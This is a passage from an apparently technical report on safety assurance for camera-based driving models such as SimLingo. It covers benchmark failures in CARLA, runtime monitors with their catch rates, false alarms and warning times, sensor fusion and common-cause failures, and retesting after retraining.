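Yu and colleagues' safety case for SimLingo gives no test results for its camera goal. They first published the case about a month before Fail2Drive appeared, so failures on that benchmark are new evidence. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which classifies defeaters from published safety cases, notes repeated calls for engineers to search for defeaters systematically. Testing on Fail2Drive's 17 types of changed situation is a good way to do this, because both the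 benchmark and the safety case are limited to CARLA.

A second benchmark, *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026), tests the claims about instructions. It starts the car twice from the same position in CARLA and gives it two different instructions, such as turning left and going straight on. Each instruction is safe and possible, so a model that follows instructions should manage both. SimLingo met all the requirements in 30 of 384 drives and succeeded with both instructions in only 2 of 192 pairs. By a looser standard it succeeded in 187 drives, so it often did part of what the passenger had asked. Many of the drives were on maps built for the benchmark, including an underground car park, which were unfamiliar to SimLingo.

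The benchmark also includes six dangerous requests: two to park in an occupied bay, and the others to overtake unsafely, tailgate, speed and cut in. SimLingo neither obeyed nor refused any of them, and none of the six drives met the safety criteria.

| Claim about SimLingo in CARLA | Evidence | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| It processes camera information properly | It hit groups of pedestrians in 87% of runs, and scored 0 at walls and 12 at unfamiliar obstacles | False as worded |
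| It comments on the current driving situation | It described following cars and cyclists that didn't exist | False for pedestrians in its lane |
| It accepts safe instructions | It fully carried out 30 of 384 | False for most instructions tested |
| It rejects dangerous instructions | It obeyed none of six, but refused none and drove safely in none | Unsupported |
| It drives safely in real rain or glare | None | Never made |

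SimLingo obeyed no dangerous instructions in six tests, but that result is compatible with a true obedience rate of up to 39 per cent. It also failed to carry out most of the ordinary instructions, so it may simply have ignored the dangerous ones.

The results still support some narrower claims, for example that SimLingo recognises partly covered stop signs and usually keeps driving past roadworks beside the road. Neither benchmark isolates the effect of rain or glare, so the results don't support any claim about weather.

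The camera claim needs different wording as well as better evidence. An outsider can't tell how much image processing and planning each contributed to SimLingo's collisions with pedestrians. A claim about behaviour is easier to test. For example, Yu and colleagues could claim that SimLingo completes about 79 per cent of short routes in CARLA's standard situations without an infraction, which was its result on Gerstenecker and colleagues' ordinary routes. That claim is accurate, but it doesn't support the top claim that SimLingo is safe enough to use, because the model fails about one ordinary route in five.

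### Choosing a response

An operator can respond to a failure in several ways, and each one changes a different part of the risk formula.

| Response | Effect on the formula | Evidence the safety case then needs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Lowers $f$ | New tests of the failure and of everything the old model did well |
| Narrow the operational design domain | Lowers $w$ | Proof that the car stays out of the condition, or notices it and leaves safely |
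| Add lidar or radar | Lowers $f$ | Tests showing that the planned path depends on the new sensor |
| Add a monitor with a fallback stop | Lowers the share of failures that cause harm | Catch rate, warning time and number of needless stops |
| Accept the risk | None | An estimate of the total risk and a reason why it is reasonable |

Narrowing the operational design domain to exclude low sun is unusually easy. The operator can calculate the sun's position for every street and minute of the year, and keep the shuttles off westbound streets before sunset. Sunlight reflected from windows or a wet road would still be a problem, and is harder to predict. Fog is harder to exclude than low sun because it can form during a trip. The car then has to recognise it in time, and NHTSA alleges that Tesla's degradation detection failed to do this.

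Retraining is worth trying when the camera image still contains the hazard, and fine-tuning on disturbed images helped the Passat. If glare hides the hazard, the operator needs another sensor, a monitor that detects glare, or a rule that keeps the shuttles out of it.

Accepting the risk can be reasonable for a small fleet if 2 harmful crashes per 100 million miles fits within a total the operator has justified. It isn't reasonable for SimLingo's failure with pedestrians, because at a failure rate of 87 per cent, and if every collision caused harm, a car would have to meet such a group less than once in 43 million miles to stay below 2 harmful crashes per 100 million miles.

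### How monitors detect trouble

*Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the camera image for fog, rain, snow, low light, glare, blur and a blocked lens, and rates the camera as healthy, degraded or critical. The car could keep a longer gap when the rating is degraded, and ask the driver to take over or begin stopping when it is critical. This kind of monitor won't help when the image is clear but the model misreads it, as SimLingo did with the photograph on the wall.

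Monitors can also use the driving model's own calculations. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, trained a small add-on to read what three existing driving models had computed about nearby road users, the road and the car's own movement. It gives each of these $N$ items a risk score $\ell_i$ and combines them as

$$\rho = \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\ell_i}\Big).$$

If 99 items score 0 and one vehicle scores 6, the ordinary average is 0.06, but $\rho$ is about 1.6. One dangerous vehicle still clearly raises $\rho$ in a busy scene.

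Access to these internal numbers may not be necessary. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Advani, Hogale and Kumar tested this on VAD, one of the same driving models. They measured how often a monitor gave a higher risk score to a bad plan than to a good one, where guessing would score 0.5. A monitor with access to VAD's internal planning numbers scored 0.868. A second monitor, which used only the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path, scored 0.924. Adding the internal numbers to it brought no clear improvement. An outside assessor could build this second monitor without the developer's network. But in the main test, a plan counted as bad if it lay more than 2 metres from the human driver's path on average, which doesn't necessarily make it dangerous.

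*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) develops a way to monitor a vision-language-action model by checking whether its planned path fits its stated reasoning. This could catch a model that describes a pedestrian but plans to drive on. It might not have caught SimLingo's collisions, because slowing down a little fits a description of following a cyclist, even if there is no cyclist.

*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) works more like an independent checker. It uses separate software to map the surroundings from the cameras and predict everyone's movement over the next three seconds. If enough of the last five checks predict a collision or a missed stop signal, a rule-based driver takes control. This driver steers around obstacles or brakes, and hands control back after 20 checks in a row without a hazard.

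### Measured catches, false alarms and warning times

Two studies of real traffic show how much harder prediction is outside a simulator. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) tried to predict when drivers would take over, and *BATON* (2026) tried to predict when control would pass from driver to car or from car to driver. The table compares them with the two monitors tested in CARLA.

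| Study | Share caught | False alarms | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, thresholds fixed in advance | 44–72% of failures | 3–6% of safe frames | 0.6–1.2 s on average, counting misses as 0 |
| Wang, Lu and colleagues | 94% of violations | 36% of takeovers unnecessary | Up to 3 s |
| *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* | 33% of 308 takeovers | 2.3% of periods without a takeover | Median 1.0 s |
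| *BATON*, best model for each task | 2–28% of transitions | 1 an hour | Median 2–3 s |

The rows measure different things. Drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting to change lanes, so the low figures from real traffic don't mean that a monitor would miss most hazards. The false alarm rates are also hard to compare. If each false alarm lasted one second, a rate of 5 per cent of frames would mean three false alarms a minute.

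The choice of monitor also depends on the driving model. On DriveTransformer, one of the three models, Liang and colleagues' monitor caught 44 per cent of failures. A simpler monitor, which measured how much the plan changed from moment to moment, caught 60 per cent with slightly fewer false alarms.

Whether a warning comes early enough depends on who brakes. At 50 km/h on a dry road, with the car braking at 7 metres per second squared, an automatic system that reacts in 0.2 seconds needs a warning 1.2 seconds before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 2.5 seconds. When Liang and colleagues' monitor caught a failure, it gave an average warning of about 1.4 to 1.8 seconds, which would be enough for the automatic system but not for the driver. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, even the automatic system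 would need 1.9 seconds.

### When the fallback doesn't prevent the crash

Catching a failure does not always prevent a crash. ARGUS intervened before 94 per cent of violations, but collisions per kilometre on Bench2Drive fell by only about 51 per cent. With perfect information about the surroundings from the simulator, collisions fell by 57 per cent. Better perception would therefore have helped only a little, and much of the problem came from late interventions or from what the rule-based driver did after taking over.

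ARGUS would probably do worse in a real car. Each check took about 365 milliseconds on the researchers' hardware, so five checks in a row would take 1.8 seconds, more than half of the three-second prediction. The rule-based driver's formula for following distance also uses a braking rate of 20 metres per second squared, about twice what ordinary tyres can achieve on dry tarmac. On a real road, the rule-based driver would have to keep longer gaps, and even longer ones in rain.

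Needless stops add a risk of their own. Let $d$ be the share of failures that the monitor catches, $s$ the share of those catches in which the fallback prevents harm, $a$ the number of needless stops per mile in the condition, and $k$ the chance that such a stop causes a harmful crash. The risk with the monitor is then

$$R' = R\,(1 - ds) + w\,a\,k.$$

The earlier estimate of 0.4 harmful crashes per 100 million miles assumed that every catch prevented harm and that the monitor never stopped the shuttle without reason. If the fallback worked after only 54 per cent of catches, as ARGUS's figures roughly imply, the rate would be 1.1.

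Suppose instead that the fallback always works, but the monitor causes one needless stop per hour of low-sun driving at 30 mph, and one such stop in 10,000 leads to a harmful crash. These stops would add 3.3 harmful crashes per 100 million miles, bringing the total to 3.7. The shuttle would be more dangerous with the monitor than without it. The monitor would make the shuttle safer only if it caused fewer than one needless stop every two hours.

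There is a strong argument for a graded response to alarms. Slowing down slightly because of a false alarm does little harm, so the operator can use a sensitive threshold for slowing and a stricter one for stopping. A full stop also isn't always the safest outcome. A shuttle that stops in a live traffic lane in fog may avoid a pedestrian but be hit from behind by a van.

Whatever threshold engineers choose, they have to trade missed violations against unnecessary takeovers. In tests on ten routes, ARGUS caught every violation when it acted on a single flagged check, but only 30 per cent of the takeovers were necessary. When it required eight flags in ten checks, 60 per cent were necessary, but it missed half of the violations.

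*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) shows the same trade-off in a vision system for landing aircraft. In the thickest synthetic fog, the system made hazardous errors on 29 per cent of images. A monitor for unusual images reduced this to about 1 per cent, but it also rejected correct results on 67 per cent of images. With the strongest change in brightness, the monitor rejected every image. Rejecting every image is safe if the aircraft has another way to land, but it effectively removes that condition from the operational design domain. With one kind of blur, the monitor rejected few images, and the hazardous error rate fell only from 39 to 33 per cent.

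### Lidar, radar and failures with a common cause

Another sensor can provide information that glare has removed from the camera image. *RAF* (2026) reports that adding lidar to a detector that used cameras and radar raised its score in bad weather from 41.5 to 66.4. (The score, average precision, falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones.) But adding a camera to a detector that used lidar and radar lowered its 3D detection score in five of seven kinds of weather. Rain and snow in the image acted as noise, and the detector had no good way to ignore it. The paper's remedy, which takes the reliability of the image into account, reduced the problem.

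Two sensors give much less protection if the same event disables both. This is a common-cause failure. The sensors may sit behind the same dirty windscreen, share a power supply or send their data to the same faulty software. Weather alone is enough to cause it. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss a pedestrian in 1 per cent of ordinary encounters and 40 per cent of those in heavy spray, and spray is present in 5 per cent of encounters. On average, each sensor misses about 3 per cent. If the failures were unrelated, both would miss the same pedestrian in about 0.09 per cent of encounters. In fact they do so in

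$$0.95 \times 0.01^2 + 0.05 \times 0.4^2 \approx 0.0081,$$

or 0.81 per cent, which is nine times as often. An engineer who multiplied the two averages would badly underestimate the risk.

Radar complements a camera better than lidar does in fog and rain because radar's longer waves pass through droplets more easily. In *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera*, Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues (2026) tested radar in systems where several vehicles share what they detect. They report large improvements in simulated fog and rain when 4D radar, which also measures height, replaced degraded lidar.

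A monitor can fail in the same conditions as the driving model it checks. ARGUS also relies on camera images, so glare could blind both at once. Sensor faults are also outside ARGUS's scope. A monitor for low sun would work better with radar.

The planner also has to use the extra sensor. TransFuser++, for example, often failed to avoid unfamiliar obstacles in Fail2Drive even though it had lidar.

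Engineers can test whether a driving model responds to lidar by adding an obstacle to the lidar data while leaving the camera image clear. If the planned path doesn't change, they can't count the lidar as protection against a blinded camera in the safety case. They should repeat the test with a glare-filled image, because the model may ignore lidar only when the camera appears to show a clear road. A separate emergency brake that responds directly to radar or lidar avoids the problem, although it will sometimes brake needlessly.

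### Training on the test

When a model fails at a wall, its developer will naturally add walls to the training data. This is sensible, but the old test then loses most of its value. A model that stops at the five walls in Fail2Drive after training on them may have learned only what those walls look like. The benchmark's rules therefore forbid training on its routes, situations or objects, but allow general pretraining on other data.

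Engineers can do better by splitting the types of failure between training and testing. If they can think of 20 unfamiliar obstacles, they can train on ten and keep the other ten for the test. They can also replace test situations they have used up, because Fail2Drive includes tools for building new ones and a rule-based driver that can check whether each one is solvable.

A monitor can be much less helpful in conditions it wasn't trained on. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) tested a monitor that adjusts an object detector's confidence threshold to the quality of the image. On images distorted as if by uneven glass, the monitor raised the detection score by 0.066 when it had been trained on this distortion and by 0.032 when it hadn't. In fog, it did slightly worse than a fixed threshold even after training on fog, because it lowered the threshold too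 far and let in false detections.

*Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out that many sensor fusion studies train and test on the same types of weather. Their results may therefore be weak evidence of how a system performs in sleet if the training data contained only rain and snow.

### When an average hides the failure

A driving model can have a good overall score and still fail completely at the task a particular claim describes. SimLingo kept 87 per cent of its average driving score on Fail2Drive's changed routes, despite its collisions with pedestrians. In Language2Drive's scenes reconstructed from real roads, the driving model Alpamayo 1.5 had a perfect safety score and 97 out of 100 for progress, but it didn't succeed with both instructions in any pair.

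The risk formula avoids part of this problem by weighting each failure by its frequency and harm. But it adds the results together, so the total can fall even if pedestrian deaths rise, as long as a repair prevents enough minor crashes. A safety case should therefore set a separate limit for each severe outcome and each group at risk, so that greater safety for passengers can't offset more danger to pedestrians.

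### Repairs that break something else

Retraining changes the whole network, so fixing one behaviour can damage another, as happened when Gao and colleagues trained a model to recover from pushes. Engineers need to rerun the old tests after every repair and compare the old and new models on each test.

Suppose the old model passes 950 of 1,000 tests and the new one passes 960. The new model may have fixed 40 old failures and introduced 30 new ones. If several of the 30 involve pedestrians, the developer shouldn't release it. Some results will change by chance, so engineers should repeat each changed test several times with both versions. Even a full set of passes only puts an upper limit on the rate of new failures, as the rule of three shows.

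A monitor also needs a new evaluation after the driving model is retrained. Liang and colleagues' monitor was trained to interpret the internal numbers of networks that did not change, and those numbers may mean something else after retraining. A monitor that doesn't use them can also become less effective, because the new model fails in different situations.

For the same reason, engineers can't simply multiply the benefits of two repairs. Suppose the low-sun monitor catches 80 of every 100 failures and misses 20. Retraining then removes 50 of the 100, all of which the monitor would have caught. Of the 50 that remain, the monitor catches 30 and misses the same 20. Multiplying the two benefits would give a risk of 0.2 harmful crashes per 100 million miles, but the risk stays at 0.4. The safety case needs a new catch rate, measured on the retrained model's failures.
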